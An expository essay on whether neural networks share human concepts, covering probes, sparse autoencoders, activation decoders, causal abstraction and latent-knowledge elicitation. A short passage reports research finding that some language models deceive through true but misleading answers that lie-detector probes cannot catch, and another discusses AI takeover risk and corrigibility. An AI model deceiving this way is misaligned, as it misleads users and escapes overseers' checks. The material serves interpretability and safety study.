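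For a gas network trained on an insulated vessel with its heater off, temperature is such a variable if each record includes accurate values of pressure and volume. It must therefore be recoverable from the layer's activations, even if the training data didn't include temperature. But the layer may not represent it along a single direction, and may only be passing on the pressure and volume. A less accurate forecast weakens the guarantee, because *h* may then leave out some of the information X₁ contains about X₂.

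Wentworth and Lorell also give informal reasons to expect networks to go further and isolate natural latents. Having to make predictions through a narrow channel favors keeping only the smallest mediator, while having to tolerate the loss of individual inputs favors tracking what several inputs reveal. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither has been proved for network training.

### Which human concepts are natural?

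The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that many different minds in the same world will converge on roughly the same concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this hypothesis explains most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will very likely kill everyone. Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

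Wentworth agrees that the outlook would be terrible if the hypothesis failed badly. A system whose ontology had no faithful translation of human concepts couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what they meant. If its goal was to keep humans around, it might replace them with something that needed fewer resources and fitted its own version of "human". Interpretability research would find only rough correlations. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

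Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his earlier statement. He expects some match for concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less match for concepts about possible actions, and much less for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings. His example is the concept "easy to understand", in place of which an AI with nothing like human effort might have seven categories for how well a problem yields to seven methods. He regards both human values and *corrigibility* (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective.

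Others in the discussion found it hard to separate reflective concepts from non-reflective ones. One list of non-reflective concepts included "marriage" along with "apple" and "gluon". One commenter objected that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say a couple had never been married while someone else would say they had, so the answer depends on who is judging.

A stronger objection is that people are part of the environment too. An AI that predicts human behaviour has a reason to represent what people find easy and what they value, even if it has no such feelings itself. Wentworth similarly suggested a year and a half later that "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for predicting people, but he thought an AI would use it very differently from a person. In the terms used for phenomenal concepts, the AI and the person could refer to the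 same property without having the same concept of it. That would be enough for translation, but it would not be a reason to expect the AI to care about the property as people do.

Values pose a further difficulty because what people say they value often differs from what they pursue. One commenter concluded that an AI therefore has nothing coherent to represent. Another replied that professed values still help to predict what people say and do, even if they don't match the rest of their behaviour. To make this disagreement more precise using the theorem, let X₁ be what a person says about her values and X₂ be what she does. A natural latent over the two can include only what both reveal. If she praises honesty and acts honestly, honesty may be part of it, but an ideal that she professes and never acts on is not. Such an ideal could still be a natural latent over other observables, such as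 what she says on different days. Choosing which observables should count requires a view about what her values are, which the theorem doesn't provide.

Wentworth's plans depend less on this question, because he would first give a powerful AI tasks in science and engineering, which he expects to require few reflective concepts. He also suspects that corrigibility isn't really reflective. He and Yudkowsky agree that translation would not be enough by itself. Even with a short, accurate mapping from a human goal to an AI's ontology, neither expects the usual training methods to make the AI reliably pursue that goal.

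## Matching internal features to human labels

To find a matching variable in a trained network, researchers either search the activations for a chosen human label or start from the activations and look for a label that fits. The translation theorem doesn't help them do this.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe starts from the label. Researchers run many inputs through the network, record the activations *h* for each, and have people mark which inputs have the property. A linear probe then estimates the probability that an input has it:

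p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the direction *w* and the constant *b* to reduce the total of this error over the examples:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it does not. For a quantity such as temperature, the probe omits σ and uses w·h + b as its prediction.

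Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019 researchers catalogued many kinds of information that probes could read from networks, but the mere presence of information still needs careful interpretation. A probe can also succeed by memorising labels. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) trained the same kind of probe on labels assigned to words at random. If the probe does almost as well on the random labels, its score on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

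A probe alone is evidence only that a network's activations match the human labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the network uses the information and researchers can make the network misrepresent an input, for example by taking an input that lacks the property and copying in activations from one that has it.

*Concept activation vectors*, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, add a check on the output. To study stripes in an image classifier, researchers train a linear classifier to distinguish activations for striped pictures from activations for random ones. The concept activation vector *v* is the classifier's direction *w* divided by its length. If g(h) is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations, then

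S = ∇g(h)·v

is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move a little towards "striped". The final score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive, and researchers compare it with the scores of vectors trained on random sets of pictures.

This gives some evidence about reference, because S depends on what the later layers do with the direction. But biased examples can distort the direction. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, *v* may point partly towards fabric, and the zebra score could rise or fall for that reason.

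### Dictionaries of features

A probe finds only what researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* starts from the activations instead. It rewrites them as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which it learns without any labels:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line computes how active each dictionary entry is, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active entries, which are the columns of W_dec. Training minimises

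L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises total activity, so most entries stay at zero for any given input. A common variant, Top-K, drops the second term and keeps only the K most active entries. Researchers call the dictionary entries features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 features on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. About 35 to 44 features were active at a time.

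The loss used in dictionary learning makes no reference to human concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method still depends on theory, since anyone who uses it assumes that features are sparse and correspond to directions. Until its features are labelled, a dictionary supplies candidates for matching to human concepts but doesn't support any claim that a feature and a human concept are identical.

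### Labelling by overlap

One way to label a feature is to compare the inputs that activate it with the inputs that people have put in a category. Suppose annotators mark 100 of 10,000 passages as about fever, and a feature is active in 120 passages, including 80 of the marked ones.

- Precision, the share of the feature's passages that are about fever, is 80/120 = 0.67.
- Recall, the share of the fever passages that the feature finds, is 80/100 = 0.80.
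- The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 80/(120 + 100) = 0.73.
- Intersection over union, another common score, is 80/(120 + 100 − 80) = 0.57.

The feature's activity fails to match the annotators' labels on only 60 passages, so its accuracy is 99.4 per cent. But a feature that was never active would score 99 per cent, so researchers prefer measures that ignore the thousands of passages where the feature is inactive and the annotators did not apply the label.

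The scores depend only on the counts, so a researcher has to read the 40 extra passages to find out what they are about. If they are about heatstroke, the feature may track high body temperature, but if they are about ovens, it may track heat in general. Even a perfect score would show only that the two sets coincide in this collection.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a set of inputs. In their theory, a model has learned a concept if it has a feature, or a group of features, whose set of inputs matches the concept's. This makes the match measurable, but it also means that two concepts that cover exactly the same inputs are, by definition, the same concept.

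### Labelling by description

Dictionaries are usually too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) follows a typical procedure, in which the language model receives the sentences that activate a feature most strongly. If the model finds a clear common pattern in them, it writes a label, such as "Rhyme Scheme". Otherwise, it marks the feature as unlabelable.

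One feature in their dictionary was active for the football club Ajax, the warship HMS Ajax and the Trojan War hero. Here one name has three referents, the reverse of Frege's case, where one planet had two names. "Ajax" describes what activates the feature well, but a reader who took it for a concept of the football club would be wrong about the other two subjects.

The strongest examples can also hide what the weaker ones have in common. Zhang and colleagues studied 36 published dictionaries for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, using the model's tokens (words and pieces of words). For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with that letter. The tokens that activated the feature approximately matched those beginning with the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. One feature for *b* was also active on "getBean" and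 "listBox". A rule describing it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The researchers conclude that the dictionary had learned something close to "the letter near the start", a concept that people can understand but would be unlikely to test for.

A description supports label match if someone can use it to predict how strongly new inputs will activate the feature, including inputs that activate it weakly or not at all. The description may also suggest a mode of presentation, but the wording comes from the language model that wrote it. Given the same ten sentences, that model might write "temperature" or "mean molecular energy", and either could be accurate.

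### Decoders that put activations into words

A more ambitious method trains a language model to read activations and answer questions about them. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced it in *LatentQA* (2024). It works roughly as follows:

1. The target model receives an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary conversation.
2. Researchers record its activations during the conversation only, so the words of the instruction are not among the positions they record.
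3. They insert these activations into a second copy of the model, the decoder, and ask it how the assistant will speak.
4. Training adjusts the decoder's weights until it gives the right answer.

In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones. The decoders could recover facts and tendencies that a model had learned in further training, even though these did not appear in its input text and the decoders had never been trained on activations from a model altered in this way. The best decoders matched or outperformed earlier activation-based methods in all four main tests.

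A decoder's correct answer does not show whether the information came from the target model's activations or from the decoder itself. Millicent Li and colleagues (2025) found that some methods for describing activations in words could pass popular tests without access to the target model's internals. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the decoder's knowledge rather than the target model's. If the decoder can tell from the activations that the text is about Paris, it can add facts about France from its own memory. A decoder trained on people's answers could likewise become a human simulator, which predicts what people would say.

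Later designs try to limit what the decoder can add. Vincent Huang and colleagues proposed the *predictive concept decoder* in December 2025. In this design, one network compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts, and another answers questions using only that list. Researchers could also have one model describe the activations in words and a second rebuild them from the description. A good reconstruction would show that the text carries the information, but the words might not have their ordinary meanings, since the two models could develop a private code.

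The methods differ mainly in how much they add to label match:

| Method | Support for label match | Evidence about reference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | On the labelled test inputs | None without a further test of use |
| Concept activation vector | On the example inputs | Some, from the effect on the output |
| Sparse autoencoder, unlabelled | None | None |
| Overlap score | On the annotated inputs | None |
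| Written description | If it predicts activity on new inputs | None |
| Verbal decoder | On questions with known answers | Little, unless the answers depend on the target model's internals |

No single method of matching a feature to a human label supports the claim that the network and people share a concept. To support that claim, researchers would have to show that the network reasons with the feature much as people reason with the concept. A fluent answer from a decoder is evidence about the decoder's reasoning rather than the network's.

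### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues' results suggest that no single size of sparse autoencoder dictionary provides a *canonical* list of a network's concepts, meaning one that is unique, complete, and made up of entries that cannot be broken down further. If sparse autoencoders found the network's own concepts, larger dictionaries should find more of them until the list was complete.

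One way to compare dictionaries is "stitching", which means moving features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Adding a feature usually improved the reconstruction if its direction was unlike every direction in the smaller dictionary (a cosine similarity below 0.7), because the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. In a dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", were unlike any in a dictionary half the size.

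Features with close counterparts usually made the reconstruction worse, because the stitched dictionary then contained the same information twice. Removing the old feature when adding its replacements fixed this. Some of these replacements came from *feature splitting*, where one broad feature becomes several narrow ones. In earlier work, for example, a feature for text in base64, a code for writing data as characters, had split into features for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

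Other features in the larger dictionaries each resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with coloured shapes. A smaller dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

Training favours the combination because of the penalty in the loss. Let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let a blue square produce their sum. With separate features, each has activity 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "blue square" feature points halfway between them, and since their sum has length √2, its activity is √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both options perfectly reconstruct the same network activations, so they differ only in how they describe those activations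 and in the resulting penalty.

To take such combinations apart, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. The second autoencoder described 49,152 features with a dictionary of 2,304 entries, using about four for each feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the breakdown explained only about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so it missed much of what distinguished the features.

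The entries, which include a capital E and Germany, are more like a rough description someone might have of Einstein, with a fact about his name mixed in. They are not parts of Einstein himself, so a direction can have simpler parts even if the thing it stands for does not. The description "famous German scientist" would not be enough to pick out Einstein, because it also fits Max Planck.

### What split features are about

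Split features can be several concepts of one property or concepts of several properties, depending on the case. Being a letter in base64 text and being a digit in base64 text are different properties, because no character has both. Being blue and being a blue square are also different properties, because a blue circle has only the first. In both cases, splitting produces a finer set of properties, much as a biologist might divide a genus into species.

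Comparing sets of inputs can mislead when the inputs are words. A small dictionary might have one feature for both "home" and its Spanish equivalent "hogar", while a larger one has a feature for each word. An overlap score would treat the two narrow features as entirely different because they have no inputs in common. But the extension that matters for reference is the set of homes rather than the set of tokens, so if each feature leads to the same inferences in the network about where people live, the two may be better treated as two concepts of one property.

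Splitting can also produce duplicate features. Two features may be active on all the same inputs but feed into different later computations, as in the gas network with two estimates of temperature. Their overlap on the data would not settle whether they refer to the same property.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, so the number of features in a dictionary is weak evidence of how many concepts the network has. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task and leave open whether canonical units exist.

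### Absorption and hierarchies

*Feature absorption* also occurs because combining directions reduces the number of active features. Suppose one feature is active for tokens that begin with *s* and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with *s*, its feature can include the direction for *s* and represent both. The *s* feature is then inactive on "short". A researcher who labelled it "begins with *s*" would find this exception puzzling, although the information about the first letter is still in the activations.

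Researchers have usually described this as a specific child feature absorbing its general parent. Zhang and colleagues found a less tidy pattern in Gemma-2-2B. In one Top-K dictionary, the *s* feature missed 682 tokens beginning with *s*, and 306 of them activated a feature for the fragment "st" instead. That feature was also active on "estanding", which does not begin with *s*. In almost every case they examined, neither feature's set contained the other's, and about half of the absorbing feature's tokens lay outside the letter altogether. Many absorbing features were for words, often together with their translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". (Unlike the Ajax feature, these seem to group tokens by meaning and not by name.)

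Human categories often form hierarchies, in which a child concept such as "tennis racket" falls under a parent such as "tennis". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions a dictionary's features must meet to form a hierarchy. Two of its measures relate to absorption, and the first is the share of inputs activating the child feature that also activate the parent. If "tennis" is active in 70 of 100 pictures that activate "tennis racket", the score is 0.7, and the other 30 pictures are cases of hard absorption.

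The second measure detects a softer form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. It is the correlation between the parent's activity and that of its most active child, over the inputs where at least one child is active. Grandien and colleagues applied their measures to dictionaries trained on visual data and found a basis for sensible hierarchies, but both forms of absorption systematically made the hierarchies worse.

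A parent feature can score high on the first measure because it is so broad that it easily includes every child. Zhang and colleagues report that as they allowed more features to be active at once, the probability that a parent was active given its child rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. The features nested properly at intermediate settings, but by the highest setting the parent was also active on unrelated inputs.

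They also compared human and learned hierarchies directly. Every token that begins with "tw" also begins with "t", so the first set is nested inside the second. Of 58,104 such pairs, only 0.8 per cent kept strict nesting between the corresponding features, and in 39 per cent both labels matched the same feature. The feature for "tw" ended up under the one for *w*, because the features track letters near the start of a token and the one for *w* was the more selective. The dictionary therefore organised categories differently from people, though some of its own hierarchies made good sense to them, such as Reuters and CNN under news media.

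### Concepts that no single feature separates

A feature with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, which limits the concepts it can pick out exactly. For example, if a model represents days as points on a line from cold to hot, a feature that is active on all mild days, between 15 and 25 degrees, is also active on either the cold days or the hot ones.

Two features can together identify mild days if one is active above 15 degrees and the other is active below 25, since both are active only between those temperatures. Each feature alone would have a low overlap score with "mild", so a researcher who checked one feature at a time might conclude that the network does not represent mild days.

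Zhang and colleagues prove the general result using *convex hulls*. The convex hull of some points is the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between them. One ReLU feature can separate a concept only if the convex hull of its examples does not overlap the convex hull of all other examples. Several features together can separate it only if its hull contains none of the other examples, but the two hulls may overlap. If a concept's examples form a ring around other examples, no such combination can separate it.

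In a two-dimensional test with a surrounded concept, the best F1 score was 0.405 with one feature and 0.887 with seven. For photographs of a tench, a type of fish, the score rose from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five. Of 15 concepts from photographs and reviews, 13 scored best with more than one feature when only ReLU dictionaries were compared. When Top-K dictionaries were included, 12 of the 15 scored best with a single Top-K feature. A Top-K feature is active only if it ranks among the k most strongly activated features, so although it can match a label well by itself, the boundary of its region also depends on other features.

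Temperature raises the same problem in real networks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as the temperature, a person's age or the day of the week. The activations lay along curved, low-dimensional shapes, such as a loop for the days of the week. Moving the activations from one part of a shape to another changed the model's output smoothly and predictably, so the shapes affect what the model does.

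Sparse autoencoders split these shapes into features that were each active over a limited stretch, and neighbouring stretches overlapped. For calendar years, some features covered a decade, while others responded to the last digit and became active every ten years. In a hypothetical example, one feature might cover 0 to 20 degrees, another 15 to 35, and a third 30 to 50. A language model shown the examples that activate each feature most strongly could well label them "cold weather", "summer" and "desert", and might never use the word "temperature".

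Each of these features covers a different temperature range, so they are concepts of different properties. Temperature is the magnitude that orders the ranges, and only the group represents it. Retraining might divide the same underlying curve into four stretches with different boundaries, which would look like a new set of concepts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the instability researchers have seen between dictionaries.

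To find such a group without knowing the concept in advance, they looked at which features tend to be active together or to exclude one another. In tests on colours, days and temperature, this method recovered the groups better than comparing the features' directions. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They describe the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the pattern less clear.

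### Concepts without a human word

A feature may be hard to label because it responds to a mix of unrelated things, or because people have no word for what it picks out. Zhang and colleagues found both cases among inputs that activate two features together. The overlap between a feature for forms of "add" and one for verbs of sorting consisted of "add", "insert" and "delete", and a rule fitted it with an F1 of 0.94. English has no everyday word for exactly this group, but a programmer would recognize it immediately. The researchers could not interpret the overlap of other pairs, even though those pairs were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

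John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people should invent words for machine concepts, as they do for other new things. They added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. One such word let people control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

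A follow-up by Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words. To check an explanation, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that people see as unrelated to the new word but that make the model behave in much the same way. On a theory that identifies a concept by its role, the new word and its synonym may express one concept for the model but two for us.

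People have always had concepts of length and variety, so the new words for them also show that a new label need not mean a new concept. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether people can acquire a concept they lack. They used AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games, and searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected.

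The researchers kept a direction only if its concept was teachable and novel. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker version of the network chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of it. They judged novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games. They then gave four grandmasters chess puzzles based on the remaining concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions to some, and tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than they had before seeing the solutions.

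The gains are modest evidence that the players learned the concepts, because there were only four players and the puzzles were good practice in any case. It is even harder to tell whether the players' concepts are the same as AlphaZero's. The players learned from examples, without a definition, and a grandmaster who finds the right move may be thinking about a trade-off between space and material that has no counterpart in AlphaZero's calculations. The study fits the claim that the players' concepts and AlphaZero's refer to the same property better than the claim that the concepts are the same. The filter for teachability also removes the concepts that would be most foreign to us.

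### Interpretability as translation

Some researchers have tried to define what a good match is before looking for one. For Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a model is interpretable to a person if translating and reasoning can happen in either order. Let *m* be the model's inference, *h* the person's, and τ the translation from the model's variables to the person's. The condition is that for every input *x*,

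τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Suppose a neural network computes the pressure of a gas from the mean energy E of its atoms as P = (2/3)(N/V)E. A person translates E into the temperature T = 2E/(3k) and applies the gas law, P = NkT/V. Substituting for T gives the same pressure, so the network is interpretable to her on this task, although she and the network may use different concepts.

Most models have too many possible inputs to check them all. A picture of 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. If ten yes-or-no concepts capture everything in the picture that matters to the answer, there are only 1,024 combinations to check. But the translation of each concept must then be *sound*, which Barbiero and colleagues define as applying to the same objects as the original. For example, "rubrum" is a sound Latin translation of "red", but "unum" ("one") is not.

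This definition requires the two concepts to apply to the same objects within a chosen set. If the objects are actual animals, "has a heart" could be a sound translation of "has a kidney". The definition also measures agreement with a person rather than with the world. A network that copies a stuck thermometer is perfectly interpretable to someone who trusts the thermometer, because the network and the person make the same mistake.

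Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, start from how people would transfer the names of human concepts to a model's variables. They imagine giving someone a knob for each human concept and a display of the model's variables. The person can name a variable after a knob if the variable stays still whenever that knob does, whatever happens to the other knobs, and if turning the knob moves the variable, on average, steadily in one direction.

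The first condition excludes a variable that copies the thermometer reading as a match for the gas temperature. If someone holds the gas at 400 kelvin and jams the thermometer at 300, that variable changes even though the gas temperature does not. The second condition excludes an arbitrary code number for each temperature, which the theorem on natural latents would allow. The cube of the temperature passes both conditions. So does mean energy in a gas, because nobody can change it without changing the temperature, or the reverse.

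The second condition also rules out each individual feature that covers a range of temperatures. As the temperature rises from 0 to 50 degrees, a feature for 15 to 35 degrees turns on and then off again. A translation that worked on groups of features could still succeed, but it would first need a way to combine the features into one variable.

Translation between human concepts and single features mostly fails. Zhang and colleagues translated each human concept into the feature that best covered it, then translated that feature back. They recovered the original concept in 0.3 per cent of cases. They tested only spelling in one model and required one feature for each concept, so their result is weak evidence about how well groups of features could match human concepts.

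Under both definitions, interpretability depends on the person. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", a word that helps explain a diagnosis to a doctor but means nothing to most patients. A person's vocabulary can also grow. If the grandmasters did learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, they could understand a translation of its play after the study that they would not have understood before, even though the program had not changed.

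## Telling apart properties that occur together

A feature can match a human label very well and still track a different property, if the two properties nearly always occur together. Suppose A and B are yes-or-no properties that agree on 99 per cent of cases. A probe's output matches A 97 per cent of the time, and its errors fall evenly across the cases. Out of 10,000 cases, the counts are:

| | Cases | Output matches A | Output matches B |
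|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 9,900 | 9,603 | 9,603 |
| A and B differ | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,700 (97%) | 9,606 (96.1%) |

Researchers who had labels only for B would report a probe for B with 96.1 per cent accuracy. On the 100 discordant cases, however, the probe's output matches A 97 per cent of the time and B only 3 per cent. The scores for A and B differ only because of these cases, since the other 9,900 add the same number of matches to both.

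The overall score against A doesn't show whether a probe tracks A or B either. A probe that tracks B with 98 per cent accuracy matches A in 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 of cases, which is also 97 per cent.

Suppose one probe tracks A and another tracks B, each with 97 per cent accuracy. When A and B differ, an output that matches A is 0.97/0.03, or about 32, times as likely from the first probe as from the second. Two such outputs raise the ratio to more than a thousand. When A and B agree, the ratio is exactly 1, so no number of these cases can show which property a probe tracks.

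### Building discordant cases

A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about ten discordant ones, so researchers usually have to create more. In the gas example, they can jam the thermometer. With text, they can write equal numbers of examples for all four combinations (both properties, A only, B only and neither), so that neither property predicts the other.

The first step in telling two properties apart is to recognize that one can occur without the other. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, argues that research on deception often assumes that lying and deceiving always occur together. A seller who is asked whether a car has ever broken down, and truthfully replies that it passed its last inspection, may deceive the buyer without saying anything false. Berger tested three open-source language models and found that some could reliably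 deceive in this way, with answers that contain no false statement for a lie detector to find.

A probe can also fail on discordant cases because of how it was trained. If its training examples included no such cases, many directions in the activations may have fitted the labels equally well, and training may have produced the wrong one. Researchers can check this by training one probe for A and another for B on examples that include discordant cases, then testing both on new discordant cases. If both succeed, the network carries information about both properties. Researchers also need to test equally unusual cases where A and B agree, because the network may handle unusual inputs badly in general.

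### Changing the activations

To find out whether the network uses the information that a probe can read, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Let *h* be a layer's activations and *v* a direction of length 1. The three common interventions are:

- Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction: h′ = h + αv.
- Ablation removes whatever lies along the direction: h′ = h − (v·h)v.
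- An *interchange intervention* takes the value along the direction from one run of the network, the source, and puts it into another, the base: h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

If ablating the direction spoils an output, that output depended on something that lay along the direction. Steering that produces the output shows that the direction is enough to cause it, at least at the strength used. But a large α can push the activations to values that no input would produce, and the network's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. An interchange moves the activations along *v* by the difference between two real runs, so at least the value it inserts is one that an input produced.

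Interventions, like probes, need cases where the two properties differ. Suppose researchers take *z* from a run with the gas at 400 kelvin and a working thermometer, and put it into a run with the gas at 300. If the forecast push on the piston rises, *z* could still represent either the temperature or the thermometer reading. To tell which, they should take *z* from a run in which the gas is at 400 but the thermometer is stuck at 300. The forecast will then rise if *z* tracks the gas temperature and stay the same if it tracks the reading.

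### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers often want to test a claim about a whole computation rather than a single variable. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that changing the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

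As a simple example, suppose a network receives four items and must answer "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, stores the result, and then compares it with the result for the second pair. Researchers suspect that a certain part of the network's activations holds the stored result.

They choose the base input *k k m n*, whose answer is "no" because only the first pair matches. They then replace the suspected part of the activations with its value from a source run. The sources *p q r r* and *p p r s* also have the answer "no". The table gives the answer each hypothesis predicts after the replacement.

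| What the replaced part holds | Source *p q r r* | Source *p p r s* |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the first pair matches | Yes | No |
| The first item | Yes | Yes |
| The final answer | No | No |

In the first column, for example, the value taken from the source is "the first pair does not match". The second pair in the base doesn't match either, so the answer becomes "yes". The first and second hypotheses predict the same answer with this source, and the first and third predict the same answer with the other source. A network that answers "yes" with this source and "no" with the other fits only the first hypothesis.

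Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. They also have to find the right part of the activations. Atticus Geiger and colleagues do this with distributed alignment search, which trains an *alignment map* to rewrite a layer's activations as an equal number of new variables. They replace the values of some of these variables, then apply the map in reverse to turn the result back into activations. The original maps only rotated or reflected the activation space, so each new variable was still a direction in it.

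### Almost any network, any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction, in this interchange sense, of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences or digital images can.
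2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions do most of the work. Since a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table, which finds what the algorithm would have computed for that input and stores it in the variables that the researchers are going to replace. After the replacement, the reverse of the map can return whichever activations produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm, whether or not the network does. (Putnam's permutation argument about reference rests on a similar freedom to choose the interpretation.)

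Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on a version of the four-item task. Interventions based on linear maps worked much less well in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which suggests that the stored results are harder to find there. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

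They obtained a more striking result with language models that had to complete sentences. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the model has to name the person Kristi gives it to. The algorithm works out the order of the names and picks the person who isn't the giver. Only the two larger of the four model sizes tested learned the task, yet non-linear maps matched untrained models of every size to the algorithm perfectly. The theorem's fifth condition therefore seems to matter little in practice.

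The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, for which the theorem does not hold. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. But the restriction assumes that networks store their variables along straight directions. If a network arranges temperatures along a curve, as the language model Llama-3.1-8B does, a linear map may miss a variable that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results intuitively more convincing but said they couldn't give a formal reason. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so even linear maps may learn part of the task.

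Researchers can report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex, as they did for probes. A simple map that scores 95 per cent is better evidence than an elaborate one that scores 98, although nobody has found a principled way to weigh accuracy against simplicity. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang tested probes on random labels, and discount any accuracy it achieves there.

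Testing on new kinds of input may be the most useful restriction. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training on limited data will find it or that it will work on other inputs. In the experiment with names, maps for the language models did well on new sentences that reused the training names, but their accuracy was low on sentences with only new names. A map that had captured how the model tracks givers and receivers should have worked for new names too.

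### Truth and its companions

Truth is hard to isolate because many other properties occur with it. True statements tend to be widely believed, likely to appear in text, and the kind of thing a helpful assistant would say. A direction that separates true statements from false ones may track any of these.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, hoped to single out truth by its logic. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, was an early attempt at the problem of eliciting latent knowledge that Christiano and colleagues had posed, and it uses no labels. It pairs each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". After adjusting the activations to remove the general difference between texts ending in "yes" and "no", it trains a probe to assign the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that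 minimise

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as those of a statement and its negation should. The second penalizes a probe that gives every statement a probability of one half. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

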